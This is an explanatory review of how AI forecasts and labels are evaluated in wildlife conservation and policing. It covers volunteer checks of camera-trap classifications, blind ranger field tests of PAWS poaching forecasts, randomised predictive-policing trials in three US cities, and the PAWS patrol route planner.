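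These mixed results make sense given the Serengeti figures. If people who decide before seeing the model's prediction change their minds less often, they keep more of their right answers and more of their wrong ones. This raises accuracy when people are usually right in disagreements with the model, as with the 80 balanced images, and lowers it when the model is usually right.

Deciding before seeing the model's prediction also gives a wildlife project a human label that the model hasn't influenced. Statisticians can then combine human labels and model predictions that were made separately. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) does this for the body condition of deer. A model scored 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which would have taken a person more than five months. The analysis combines the model's confidence scores with 92 human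 scores.

Reviewers who have learned from a model's predictions may still be influenced by them after the predictions are hidden. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment with 199 people in which those helped by a biased AI made more classification errors than those who worked alone. They made fewer errors once the AI was removed, but still more than the other group. A project that needs independent labels should probably get some of them from people who haven't worked with the model.

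### Volunteers who check camera-trap labels

Human review is still a common final check on camera-trap labels, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), and there is good evidence that it corrects many mistakes. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) compared labels from Snapshot Serengeti with expert labels for 5,314 sets of photographs. The model's labels were wrong 34.89 per cent of the time. When volunteers also reviewed the images, the error rate fell to 8.73 per cent.

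The model would do better on an ordinary batch of images, because the researchers included every available record of rare species. People often helped most with these species. The model misidentified 83 per cent of caracals, usually as lions, and volunteers reduced that to 3 per cent.

This is compatible with the finding that people were right on only about 60 per cent of deferred images. Huebner and colleagues left out empty scenes and pictures the experts couldn't identify, and their volunteers had field guides and example photographs. Most importantly, several volunteers voted on each set of photographs, whereas Bondi and colleagues scored each person separately.

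Voting helps only on images that most people would get right. Suppose five people vote on each deferred Serengeti image, and the images are split into those the model got right and those it got wrong, with all the images in each group equally hard. Taking the majority answer would raise accuracy from 66 to about 78 per cent on the images the model got right. Accuracy would stay at about 51 per cent on the others, because taking a majority doesn't improve accuracy when people are guessing.

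Voting increases the error rate when most people make the same mistake. It raised the error rate for aardwolves from 37 to 45 per cent because so many volunteers chose striped hyena. Huebner and colleagues think some were eager to see a hyena. The error rate for Thomson's gazelles, which look much like Grant's gazelles and impala, also rose, from 7.2 to 9.5 per cent.

The study supports having people check the model's labels, but it can't show whether they should see those labels first, because it didn't compare volunteers who saw them with volunteers who didn't. The study that Ferguson describes can't show this either, because it removed human reviewers. Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues (2023) come closer to answering the question in *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife*. They gave people images on which a model had drawn boxes around possible animals, and concluded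 that whether the boxes help or hinder depends on how well the model performs.

A project can work this out for each species by checking a sample against expert labels. For wildebeest and zebra, the Serengeti model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, so a few volunteers could confirm its labels quickly. Images that may show aardwolves should go to an expert even when the volunteers agree.

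## Field tests that hid risk scores from rangers

Rangers who know that a model rates an area as high risk may search it more carefully and find more snares, which would make the forecast look accurate whether or not it was. Researchers testing PAWS forecasts in Uganda and Cambodia therefore came to rely on *blind tests*, in which they sent rangers to areas without telling them the risk scores.

### How a worthless forecast can pass a test

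Suppose a model labels 100 cells high risk and 100 low risk, but 25 cells in each group have snares, so the labels don't predict where snares are. A team searching a cell with snares has a 20 per cent chance of finding them in one hour, 36 per cent in two and 49 per cent in three.

If the rangers don't know the labels, they might spend two hours in every cell. They would find snares in nine cells of each group, and the test would show that the forecast is useless. If they know the labels, they might spend three hours in each high-risk cell and one hour in each low-risk cell. They would find snares in 12 high-risk cells and five low-risk ones, so the high-risk cells would seem to have more than twice as much poaching. Those finds would also enter the records that train the next model, which would learn the same false pattern.

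Researchers can correct for extra hours or kilometres if somebody recorded them, but not for rangers looking under more bushes along the same path. In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues say they hid the labels from rangers in their own test because knowing them could have influenced where the rangers walked and how much they detected.

### One month in two neglected areas

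Kar, Ford and colleagues ran the first test for one month in Queen Elizabeth National Park and reported it in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017). They chose two areas of about nine square kilometres each where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely patrolled. The model rated both areas as high risk, so there was no difference in ratings to hide from the rangers. The researchers gave the rangers GPS points, and the rangers used their own knowledge to decide exactly where to look.

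The rangers found an elephant that poachers had killed for its tusks, a roll of elephant snares, a working wire snare and a store of ten antelope snares. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues later reported 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around the same areas from 2003 to 2015.

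That comparison overstates the model's success. Nineteen of the 25 finds were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, all recorded in the second week. The other six compare with an average of about two. Three of those six were classed as snaring and small-scale poaching of animals, and about one month in 11 had produced at least three finds in that category without the model.

The old average is also low partly because rangers seldom went there. A team that visits a valley once a year records no snares in the other 11 months, however many are there. Almost any neglected area might look worse than its old average after a month of patrols. To separate the model's contribution from the effect of more patrolling, the researchers would have needed to send rangers to equally neglected areas that the model rated low risk.

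### A controlled test in Queen Elizabeth

The next test included low-risk areas. Gholami and colleagues drew up 544 possible patrol areas, each three kilometres by three and no more than five kilometres from a patrol post. They left out areas that rangers had patrolled unusually often or unusually rarely, so that the model had similar data on all 544. Fifty areas counted as high risk because the model predicted attacks in at least five of their nine cells. The other 494 counted as low risk, including some where the model predicted attacks in four cells.

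The researchers chose 27 non-overlapping areas, with no more than two for each post. Rangers patrolled them alongside their normal duties from November 2016 to March 2017, without knowing which group each area belonged to. The later summary calls this an eight-month test, but its forecast dates and results are the same, so five months is probably right. The researchers counted only signs of snaring inside the chosen areas.

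| Risk group | Areas | Kilometres walked | Kilometres per area | Snaring finds | Finds per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 129.5 | 25.9 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Low | 22 | 322.3 | 14.7 | 4 | 0.01 |

Gholami and colleagues say that rangers found twelve times as much per kilometre in the high-risk areas. They got that figure by dividing rounded rates, and the unrounded rates give about nine times. Both ratios are less impressive because three of the five areas had no finds. The researchers report a mean of 3 finds per area and a standard deviation of 5.20, which is only possible if one area had 12 finds and another had 3.

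One high-risk area produced 12 of the 19 finds in the whole test. Even if the risk labels had been assigned at random, that area would have had a 5 in 27 chance, or about 19 per cent, of being labelled high-risk. If rangers walked similar distances in each high-risk area, the other four had about 0.03 finds per kilometre. That is more than twice the rate in the low-risk areas, but below the 0.04 that rangers averaged across the whole park during the same months a year earlier.

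The test is encouraging evidence that the model can distinguish riskier areas from safer ones. On records from 2016, the new model had scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed poaching and false alarms, compared with 0.51 for the model from the first test. The field test doesn't show that this advantage carried over to the field, as the paper claims, because the rangers tested only the new model's forecasts and nobody knows how well the old model would have chosen areas.

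The rangers also walked 77 per cent farther in the average high-risk area than in the average low-risk one, even though they hadn't seen the labels. The same thing happened in the next park, where it affected the results more.

### More walking in Murchison Falls

For Murchison Falls, the researchers sorted areas into high, medium and low risk and again gave them to rangers without the labels. These trials ran from late 2017 into 2018, and Xu and colleagues describe them together with later trials at Srepok. In both parks, the researchers chose blocks of cells that rangers had rarely patrolled. Rangers know little about such places, so what they find there depends less on their memory of where snares used to be. A good forecast is also most useful to a park in these places.

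In the first trial, rangers found signs of poaching in 33 per cent of the high-risk cells and 20 per cent of the low-risk cells. But they made fewer finds per kilometre in the high-risk cells (0.08) than in the low-risk ones (0.16). The order reverses because they walked much farther in the high-risk cells. Dividing the share of cells with finds by the finds per kilometre gives about 4.2 kilometres per high-risk cell and 1.25 per low-risk cell.

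The share of cells with finds favours the group where rangers walked more, since a longer patrol has more chances to come across a snare. Dividing by distance overcorrects for this, because the trial counted only whether rangers found poaching in a cell. Each cell could therefore contribute at most one find, and every kilometre a team walked there after finding its first snare lowered the rate.

The two effects could produce the entire result on their own, even if both groups had the same risk. If 35 per cent of the cells in each group had signs of poaching, and each kilometre gave rangers a 50 per cent chance of finding them, rangers would find poaching in 33 per cent of the cells after 4.2 kilometres, or 0.08 detections per kilometre. After 1.25 kilometres they would find it in 20 per cent, or 0.16 detections per kilometre. These are exactly the published figures.

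The high-risk cells had more poaching if rangers' true chance of finding at least one snare per kilometre, in a cell that had snares, was above about 50 per cent, and the low-risk cells had more if it was below that. In the search experiment by O'Kelly and colleagues, teams found roughly 11 per cent of the snares per kilometre. If rangers in Murchison Falls found each snare at the same rate, a cell would need about six snares to reach 50 per cent. Nobody knows how many snares the cells had, so we can't tell from the first trial which group had more poaching.

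Xu and colleagues report that the differences between risk groups are statistically significant, and their p-value for Murchison Falls follows from the counts in their table. But the test shows only that the groups differed by more than chance would explain, and the reason could be that rangers did not search them equally. Even if they did, the first trial is weak evidence of a difference between high-risk and low-risk cells. If rangers had a 20 per cent chance of finding poaching in any cell, whatever its risk group, they would find it in at least six of 18 high-risk cells about 13 per cent of the time.

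It isn't clear why rangers who didn't know the scores walked farther in the high-risk cells. Perhaps those cells had better paths or lay on the way to somewhere else, or the rangers recognised good poaching country. They may also have found a snare and stayed to look for more. This last explanation is the most problematic, because the poaching would then have caused the extra walking, and dividing finds by distance would make the model look less accurate than it was. If a team finds a snare in the first kilometre and walks another four searching around it without finding another, the cell's rate falls from 1 find per kilometre to 0.2.

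Researchers could avoid most of this problem by comparing only what rangers found in the first kilometre they covered in each cell. That would require more frequent position records than these parks typically had, since when positions are logged every 30 minutes, a ranger can cross most of a cell between records.

### Similar effort in Srepok

The Srepok trials ran from December 2018 to March 2019. In February and March, rangers covered similar distances in each cell whatever its risk group:

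| Risk group | Cells searched | Cells with poaching | Share with poaching | Kilometres | Kilometres per cell | Finds per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 7 | 32% | 71.5 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 25 | 2 | 8% | 69.6 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Low | 34 | 0 | 0% | 89.1 | 2.6 | 0 |

Both measures put the groups in the same order, so a park's preference between them doesn't matter here. Rangers made seven finds in the high-risk cells and none in the low-risk cells. They travelled about 24 per cent farther in each high-risk cell than in each low-risk one, but even if finds had risen in direct proportion to distance, that would have produced only 24 per cent more of them. The low-risk group received the most patrolling in total, so the lack of finds there wasn't due to a lack of effort.

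A standard chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.0009, so differences this large would be very unlikely if the three groups had the same risk. Xu and colleagues published larger p-values for the two Srepok trials than their table implies, and it isn't clear how they calculated them.

The standard test probably overstates the evidence because it treats each cell as independent. The cells were in blocks, and one poacher can lay a line of snares across several neighbouring cells. If all seven finds came from two blocks, they would count as closer to two pieces of evidence than seven. A fairer analysis would compare whole blocks, as the Queen Elizabeth example shows. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a PAWS model can rank places that rangers hardly know.

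The result is weaker evidence that the low-risk cells were safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of them had snares and a patrol had a 30 per cent chance of finding those in a given cell. Rangers would then find no snares in any of the 34 cells about 36 per cent of the time. A manager could reasonably send the next patrol to a high-risk cell, but shouldn't conclude that nobody poaches in the low-risk ones.

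### A thousand snares in a month

The best-known result from Srepok is that rangers removed about 1,000 snares in the first month of testing, compared with their usual two or three hundred a month. This probably saved many animals. But the result compares one month with earlier months, and several things changed at once.

The rangers were searching places they had rarely visited, where snares may have built up. If poachers set 20 snares a month in a block and each lasts a year unless someone removes it, a team that arrives after a year without patrols could find up to 240. A month later, it could find only 20 new ones, even if the poachers' behavior and the forecast had not changed. Sending rangers to neglected blocks at random might therefore also have found more snares than usual.

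Timing may have helped too, since motorbike patrols can reach more of the sanctuary after the wet season. The test may also have changed how hard the rangers worked. An adviser to the sanctuary reported that the rangers were sceptical at first, but their morale rose as they saw what the system could do, and they wanted to spend more time in the field. Hiding the risk labels doesn't prevent this, because the rangers still knew they were trying out a new system.

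Some of the 1,000 snares may have come from outside the test blocks. Xu and colleagues report signs of poaching in 32 cells that month, but their results table includes only 19, so the other 13 were presumably outside the blocks. The comparison between risk groups avoids all these problems, because teams searched high-risk and low-risk cells in the same season and with the same enthusiasm.

### What blind tests leave unanswered

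None of the rangers in the controlled tests knew the risk scores. The tests can therefore show whether a forecast ranks places correctly, but not whether rangers find more when they know the ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that revealing the scores would help, but they had no group of informed rangers, so they could not test this.

It's a plausible suggestion. The extra searching that would ruin a test of the forecast is exactly what a park wants if the forecast is good. In the earlier example, rangers who knew the labels spent three hours in each high-risk cell and one hour in each low-risk cell. With worthless labels, this slightly lowered the number of cells where they found snares, from 18 to about 17. But the total depends on how many cells in each group really have snares:

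| Cells with snares, high-risk group | Cells with snares, low-risk group | Finds when rangers don't know the labels | Finds when rangers know the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 18 | 21.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 18 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 40 | 18 | 12.9 |

Knowing the labels increases finds by about 20 per cent if the forecast is good and lowers them by 28 per cent if it has the risks backwards. The Srepok results make a backwards forecast unlikely there, so showing rangers the labels would probably help if they respond by moving their time in this way. But nobody has measured how they respond. They might search low-risk cells so carelessly that they miss more there than they gain elsewhere, or they might ignore the labels, in which case showing them would make no difference.

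The tests also don't compare the model with the people it is meant to help. The researchers deliberately avoided the blocks that rangers knew best, and they chose the destinations themselves. A warden might have picked better blocks or much worse ones. Gholami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Queen Elizabeth that came closer to this comparison. In it, Critchlow and colleagues sent rangers to three areas chosen to increase the number of finds per kilometre, and detections rose significantly in two of them. That experiment tested whether redirecting patrols helps, whereas a blind comparison of high-risk and low-risk areas tests whether the map is accurate.

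### The pilots planned for WildFlow

Each test used a newer model than the one before, so none of these results directly validates WildFlow, the model that separates the chance of poaching from the chance of detecting it. Kong and colleagues plan pilots in Murchison Falls and Cross River that closely follow the design of the earlier trials. They will choose areas with little past patrolling, sort cells into high, medium and low risk, and give rangers patrol plans without the risk labels. They will measure snares found per kilometre and whether the higher-risk groups produce more detections.

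The main improvement is that the researchers intend to keep patrol effort similar across the three groups, which would avoid the problem in Murchison Falls. This may be hard even if the plan assigns four kilometres to every cell, because rangers who find a snare will want to keep looking, and it would be irresponsible to stop them. The researchers could let them continue and analyse only the planned four kilometres.

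Snares per kilometre is also easily skewed, because one poacher can set a dozen in the same place. Another area like the one with 12 finds in Queen Elizabeth could decide the result of the pilots. Counting separate blocks with at least one find would be less precise but harder for a single poacher to distort.

The blocks should also be far enough apart that displaced poachers don't distort the comparison. If rangers drive poachers from a high-risk block into a neighboring low-risk one, the forecast will look less accurate than it was.

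No results from these pilots seem to have appeared by late 2026. Even a clear success wouldn't settle whether rangers should see the risk scores, since the scores would once more be hidden from all of them. Kong and colleagues also don't say how they would make their later comparison with rangers' intuition.

### A trial of showing or hiding the scores

Risk scores could help rangers choose better places to patrol and search better once they get there. A trial that gave the map to only some teams would not separate these effects. It would be simpler to test the search first. Researchers could randomly choose equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk blocks, assign teams to them, and give every team the same number of hours. Only half the teams would know their blocks' risk scores, but all teams could divide their hours between blocks as they liked.

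The main outcome should be the total number of cells where each team finds poaching, across high-risk and low-risk blocks. If researchers counted only the high-risk blocks, informed teams could look better just because they had neglected the low-risk ones.

Each team should stay in the same group, either with or without the risk map, for the whole trial. Rangers who have seen the map for one season will remember which kinds of terrain it marked as high risk, even after they stop seeing it. Teams at the same post also talk to one another, so it may be safer to assign each post to a single group. The trial then needs to be larger, because ten posts with 20 patrols each provide less evidence than 200 independent patrols.

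The biggest obstacle is the size of the trial needed. In February and March 2019, rangers in Srepok found poaching in nine of 81 cells, or 11 per cent. Suppose showing rangers the scores raised that rate by a fifth, as in the example with a good forecast. Researchers would need about 3,400 cell searches in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if every search were independent. Together, the two groups would be more than 80 times the size of the Srepok trial. If showing the scores doubled the finds, about 170 searches per group would be enough, but few people would expect so large an effect.

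Dummy snares offer a cheaper way to answer part of the question. *Detecting wildlife poaching*, by van Doormaal, Lemieux and colleagues, presents an experimental method for estimating how often patrols detect poaching and for comparing patrol strategies. A show-or-hide trial could adapt this method by planting the same number of harmless snares in high-risk and low-risk blocks, so researchers would know how many there were to find. If informed teams found more snares in the high-risk blocks and fewer in the low-risk ones than uninformed teams did, the labels must have changed how they searched.

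If uninformed teams find 20 per cent of the dummy snares, detecting an increase to 24 per cent in the high-risk blocks would take about 1,700 chances to find a snare in each group, or 3,400 in all. The Cambodian experiment provided about 2,700, with 886 dummy snares and three searches of every plot. A trial would need more than 3,400 because snares in the same plot aren't independent, but a few parks working together could run it.

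Dummy snares can't show whether the forecast is right about real poachers, so researchers would have to combine them with blind tests. The blind tests would estimate how much more poaching there is in high-risk blocks, and the dummy snares would show how rangers shift their attention when they know the scores. Together, the results would indicate whether the extra snares found in some blocks outweigh those missed in others.

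A second trial could then test whether the map helps teams choose where to patrol. Some teams would plan their own patrols with the map and others without it, for the same number of days, and researchers would compare everything they found. The teams with the map could not be blind to the risk scores, because the trial would test how well they use them. In both trials, a park should still warn every team about armed camps or other known dangers, even if the warning reveals that a block is high risk.

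## Randomised trials of forecasts given to police patrols

The controlled park tests couldn't show what difference seeing a risk score makes, because no ranger saw one. Police researchers have come closer in three American trials, where they randomly chose which forecast officers would receive, or whether officers would receive one at all. If the groups were large enough and the police followed the plan, the forecast or the orders that came with it probably caused any difference in results. Only one trial compared telling officers about a forecast with assigning them to act on it.

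### An algorithm against analysts in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. For each patrol period, the analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 squares, each 150 metres wide, to predict where burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars would occur. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers visited the squares when they had time and decided for themselves what to do there.

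The algorithm estimated the rate of crime in each square, λ, from the past year's reports:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's steady rate. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. The steady rate seems to have mattered most. In the Southwest division, 97 per cent of the algorithm's squares reappeared on the next day's map, compared with 27 per cent of the analyst's, because the analyst mainly followed the latest crimes.

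Because patrols may prevent the crimes that a map forecasts, the researchers also scored each map in Southwest on days when officers had the other one. They ran a further test in two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map.

| Share of crimes inside the marked squares | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest, map not in use | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| All three Los Angeles divisions, map in use | 4.2% | 2.2% |
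| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |

In Los Angeles, the algorithm predicted the locations of about twice as many crimes as the analysts did, but about 95 per cent of crimes still happened outside its squares. The analysts also set a modest standard, since in Southwest, Maidstone and Sevenoaks they did not do significantly better than a map marking the squares with the most crimes in the past week. The analysts worked from maps and intelligence files, so the result doesn't show how the algorithm would compare with officers who patrol the streets.

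The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared the number of crimes in a division each day with the minutes that officers spent in the marked squares. On the algorithm's days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrolling, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 14 per cent. On the analysts' days, the reduction per minute was less than half as large and not statistically significant. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.44).

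The 7.4 per cent figure is also relative to no patrols in the squares, and nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers went there when they had time between radio calls, so they probably stayed longer on quiet days, when there may have been less crime anyway.

Because the maps were assigned to days at random, a more direct test is to compare total crime on days with each map. The paper's counts work out at 5.6 crimes a day in Foothill and 8.4 in Southwest with either map, and in North Hollywood at 8.7 with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1 per cent lower on the algorithm's days, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way. If the per-minute estimates are right, the difference should have been about 4 per cent, which the trial was too small to detect. Two of the paper's seven authors had founded PredPol, a company that sells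 forecasts to police, and three others advised it.

The trial shows that a forecast can be twice as accurate as the alternative without visibly reducing crime, at least when officers follow it only in their spare time. It can't show whether a forecast is better than none, because officers had a map every day. It also can't show whether they would have trusted a colleague's map more than a computer's, because they didn't know who or what had drawn it.

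### Telling officers or assigning them in Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested stronger orders by randomly dividing 20 police districts into four groups of five. The control districts had no access to the forecasts. In the "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which areas the software had selected and were asked to pay attention to them when they could. The other two groups got the same briefing, but each district also assigned a car to patrol the selected areas and excused its officers from most other work. One group used marked police cars and the other used unmarked cars, often with officers in plain clothes.

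For each eight-hour shift, the software marked three squares in each district, each about 150 metres wide. Because cars had to drive through the surrounding streets, the researchers also counted crimes in the neighbouring squares. They tested the forecasts on property crime for three months in 2015, then reassigned the districts and spent another three months on violent crime.

| What districts received | Property crimes compared with control districts | 95% range | Violent crimes compared with control districts |
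|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more | 56% more |
| Briefing and unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more | 4% more |
| Briefing and marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more | 24% more |

Only the marked cars had a promising result, and it could be due to chance. Compared with the briefing alone, they were associated with about 38 per cent fewer property crimes, but a rough calculation gives a 95 per cent range from 75 per cent fewer to 50 per cent more. The trial therefore offers some evidence, though far from proof, that assigning officers works better than informing them.

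The ranges are so wide because there was little crime to prevent. During the property phase, the forecast areas in the five control districts had only 68 crimes in total, or about one a week per district. A 31 per cent reduction would have prevented about 21. The same areas had only 24 violent crimes in the second phase, so the increases in the last column mean very little. *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, calls the rise in violent crime in the awareness districts statistically significant, but the original paper gives a p-value of 0.15, which is not significant by the usual standard.

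Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, worked out whether four alternative designs would have made the trial more sensitive. Only one had acceptable statistical power, and it used larger forecast areas, where crimes were more common. (The title refers to a papal visit that fell between the two phases.)

Even a precise result for the awareness districts would have been hard to interpret. The police cars had no tracking devices and the researchers rode only in the assigned cars, so nobody knows whether officers who heard the forecast at roll call spent more time in the marked areas. They may have ignored the forecast, which a department could fix with firmer orders. Or they may have gone to the marked areas without preventing any crime, which firmer orders would not fix.

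The trial also had no group with an assigned car and no forecast, so it can't show whether the forecast made the patrols more effective. If marked cars do reduce crime, they might have done as well in places chosen by an experienced sergeant. The comparison with the awareness districts shows only the effect of adding a car to the forecast. Assigning a car wasn't enough by itself, since the unmarked cars had much the same orders and no apparent effect, perhaps because people couldn't see that they were police.

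Assignment also caused problems. Departments took the cars from other duties, and Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, report that some officers were angry about leaving colleagues to handle the calls. The rules let them back up officers who asked for help, but many didn't understand this early in the trial. Others thought the software had put the squares in the wrong places. But one officer with years in her district liked the assignment because it took her down streets she had never patrolled. She might not have gone there if she had been free to ignore the forecast.

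### Commanders' choices in Shreveport

In a 29-week trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, police commanders decided how to use the forecasts. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial and published its report in 2014. The police sorted six districts into four with high crime and two with less, then randomly chose half of each group to receive forecast maps. The other three districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. All six districts had money for overtime patrols against property crime, which was meant to isolate the effect of the forecasts.

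The forecasts came from a statistical model that marked blocks about 120 metres wide as likely to have a crime in the coming month. The model was overconfident, because blocks in its top category were supposed to have at least a 60 per cent chance of a crime that month, but in an earlier check only a quarter of them had one. The marked blocks also changed little from month to month, and some officers said they already knew where these blocks were.

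Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a common strategy, but the meetings never took place. The police chief had agreed to let the team choose districts at random, but the team had no authority to tell commanders what to do with the maps. The two commands that received them used them very differently:

| | Command 1 (two districts) | Command 2 (one district) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Two officers in each, excused from routine calls | One officer in each, also answering calls |
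| Main targets | People with serious records or warrants | Drugs, truancy and people with warrants |
| Supervision | A dedicated sergeant | A supervisor with other duties |
| Overtime | 4,062 hours | 1,172 hours |

Overtime also fell, from more than 1,100 hours in August to 410 in September. Officers were ill, injured or on leave, and some preferred other overtime work. Over the whole trial, officers worked about 6,000 hours in the control districts and about 5,200 in the forecast districts.

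Compared with the same months in 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and by 24 without them. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the forecasts could have reduced crime by a third or increased it by a quarter.

The differences in practice made a real effect harder to detect. If Command 1's approach had cut crime by 20 per cent and Command 2's had done nothing, the average fall across the three districts would have been about 13 per cent. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 per cent or more. Even if the average had been large enough to detect, the trial could not have shown whether the cause was the map, the number of officers or the way they questioned people.

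Crime fell by 35 per cent in Command 1 during the first four months, compared with its control districts. RAND treats this result as exploratory because the researchers found it after dividing the data by command and period. The more intensive patrols may not explain the drop, since it continued in September and October, when officers were working far fewer hours. In November and December, the control districts did better, perhaps because they had increased their own patrols against holiday thefts.

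If a police force intends to hand out maps and let commanders decide how to use them, its trial should test that policy. But different commanders will do different things, so the trial needs many of them, and Shreveport had two. To test the map itself, both groups would have to follow the same tactics for the same number of hours. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends this, and suggests first checking whether forecast maps and ordinary crime maps send officers to different places.

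More than a decade later, police researchers still lack good answers. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), one speaker says that randomised trials could help validate the forecasts, and Ratcliffe says that even accurate forecasts need well-run patrols. As of late 2026, there seems to be no newer trial comparing telling officers about forecast areas with assigning them there.

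### From city blocks to parks

The police trials counted crimes that victims had reported. People don't report every burglary, but they can report one whether or not a patrol car was nearby. Parks rely on rangers to find snares, so changing where rangers go also changes how many snares are counted.

Suppose an area has 100 snares and ordinary patrols find 20 of them. When the park adds patrols there, poachers cut back to 70 snares, but rangers now find about 25, or 36 per cent. Recorded snaring has risen by a quarter, although actual snaring has fallen by 30 per cent. A park that judged the trial as the police did would conclude that the extra patrols had made things worse. The park could avoid this error by having separate teams search every area with equal effort at the end of the trial, without telling them which areas had received extra patrols.

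The Los Angeles trial could switch maps from day to day because the researchers assumed that one day's patrol had little effect on the next day's crime. Daily switching would not work in a park, because a snare that rangers remove on Monday is still gone on Tuesday, whichever map they use then. The records from Queen Elizabeth suggest that patrols can affect poaching for much longer. A park would have to keep each area in the same group for at least a season, which would leave far fewer units to compare. A trial with six parks would be no larger than Shreveport's.

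Distance affects what rangers can do with a forecast. The usual cell in a poaching model covers one square kilometre, about as much as 44 of the Los Angeles squares. Police officers in Los Angeles could visit a square between radio calls, and they stayed 20 minutes on average. A ranger on foot can't make a quick visit to a cell ten kilometres away. If rangers hear about the forecast after someone has planned their route, they can use it only to search more carefully in the cells already on that route. A fair test of awareness in a park therefore requires giving the map to the person who chooses the route before they choose it.

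Assigning patrols to forecast areas may also work differently in conservation. Marked police cars probably deter people who see them, but poachers seldom see rangers. A patrol in a remote valley helps mainly by finding snares, so it achieves little if it searches badly. Rangers also don't face a constant stream of emergency calls, so they may be freer than Philadelphia's officers to act on a forecast without a direct order.

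The last difference is in the data behind the forecasts. The Los Angeles algorithm kept receiving crime reports from the whole division, even on days when officers followed the analyst's map. A poaching model is trained mainly on records from places where rangers patrol. If some teams follow the model and others follow a warden, each group's patrols will change the records used for the next forecast. For example, if the warden's teams find many snares in a valley that the model had rated low, and the model then raises its rating, the model's teams will go there the following month and the model will be credited with the warden's discovery. Researchers could prevent this by using one fixed forecast for the whole trial, or by updating each group's forecast only with that group's patrol reports.

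## How deployed systems divide recommendation from decision

The police researchers could assign some officers to act on a forecast and others only to hear about it. Parks that use forecasts and alarms every day have to divide decision-making authority themselves. Staff given a risk map still have to plan the whole patrol, while staff given a suggested route can accept or change it. When a live alarm goes off, they may have only minutes to decide whether to send anyone. Most accounts of these arrangements come from the people who built the systems. These accounts are fairly good evidence of who receives what and who gives the orders, but they don't show that another arrangement would catch fewer poachers.

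### A route across the water

*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), written by the planner's developers, gives the most detailed account of a route planner in use. They tested the first version for three days in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2014, then for four days in a Malaysian forest that November. One of the Ugandan routes crossed a body of water, so the rangers walked along the shore instead. In Malaysia, a recommended route went north up a slope that was far too steep, so the team went north-west, where the ground rose more gently. Both teams overrode the recommendation because of the terrain, not because they disagreed about where the poachers were.

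The first version also calculated how often to cover each cell without checking whether a team could walk the resulting routes. Suppose a base camp is in one cell, and a day's patrol can cover that cell and one of its three neighbours. A plan that covers the neighbours on 20, 50 and 50 per cent of days is impossible, because those figures add up to 120 per cent.

Fang and colleagues went on patrol with the Malaysian team, then rebuilt the planner around what they call a street map. The planner still ranks cells of one square kilometre, but it now describes the terrain in squares 50 metres wide and links them along ridges, streams and old patrol tracks. Tigers and other animals travel along these features, so poachers set traps there. Rangers also find these routes easier to walk than open slopes.

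The new planner converts climbing into an equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes, every kilometre of ascent counts as eight extra kilometres of walking. Climbing 250 metres over a one-kilometre step of the old grid therefore counts as three kilometres towards the daily limit of ten. The planner rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees.

Even with the street map, there are about a trillion possible routes. The software's first program calculates how often patrols should ideally cover each cell, allowing for more uncertainty about animals in cells that rangers seldom visit. A second program then looks for walkable routes that achieve that coverage. If it finds none, it returns a rule the plan has broken, such as the limit of one neighbour a day, and the first program recalculates the coverage.

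Some routes led to a mountaintop, a short way down the other side and back up, only because the planner's waypoints lay on the edges of cells. The researchers learned that patrollers would skip the descent and added the mountaintops as waypoints.

### What the planner leaves to people in Malaysia

People make choices before and after the software runs. The patrol leader picks the base camp, and staff can set the share of patrols that explore new ground. For example, a setting of 20 per cent with a margin of 5 would send between 15 and 25 per cent of patrols on exploratory routes. The software then suggests about 12 routes, each with a probability, and a human planner uses them to make the plan.

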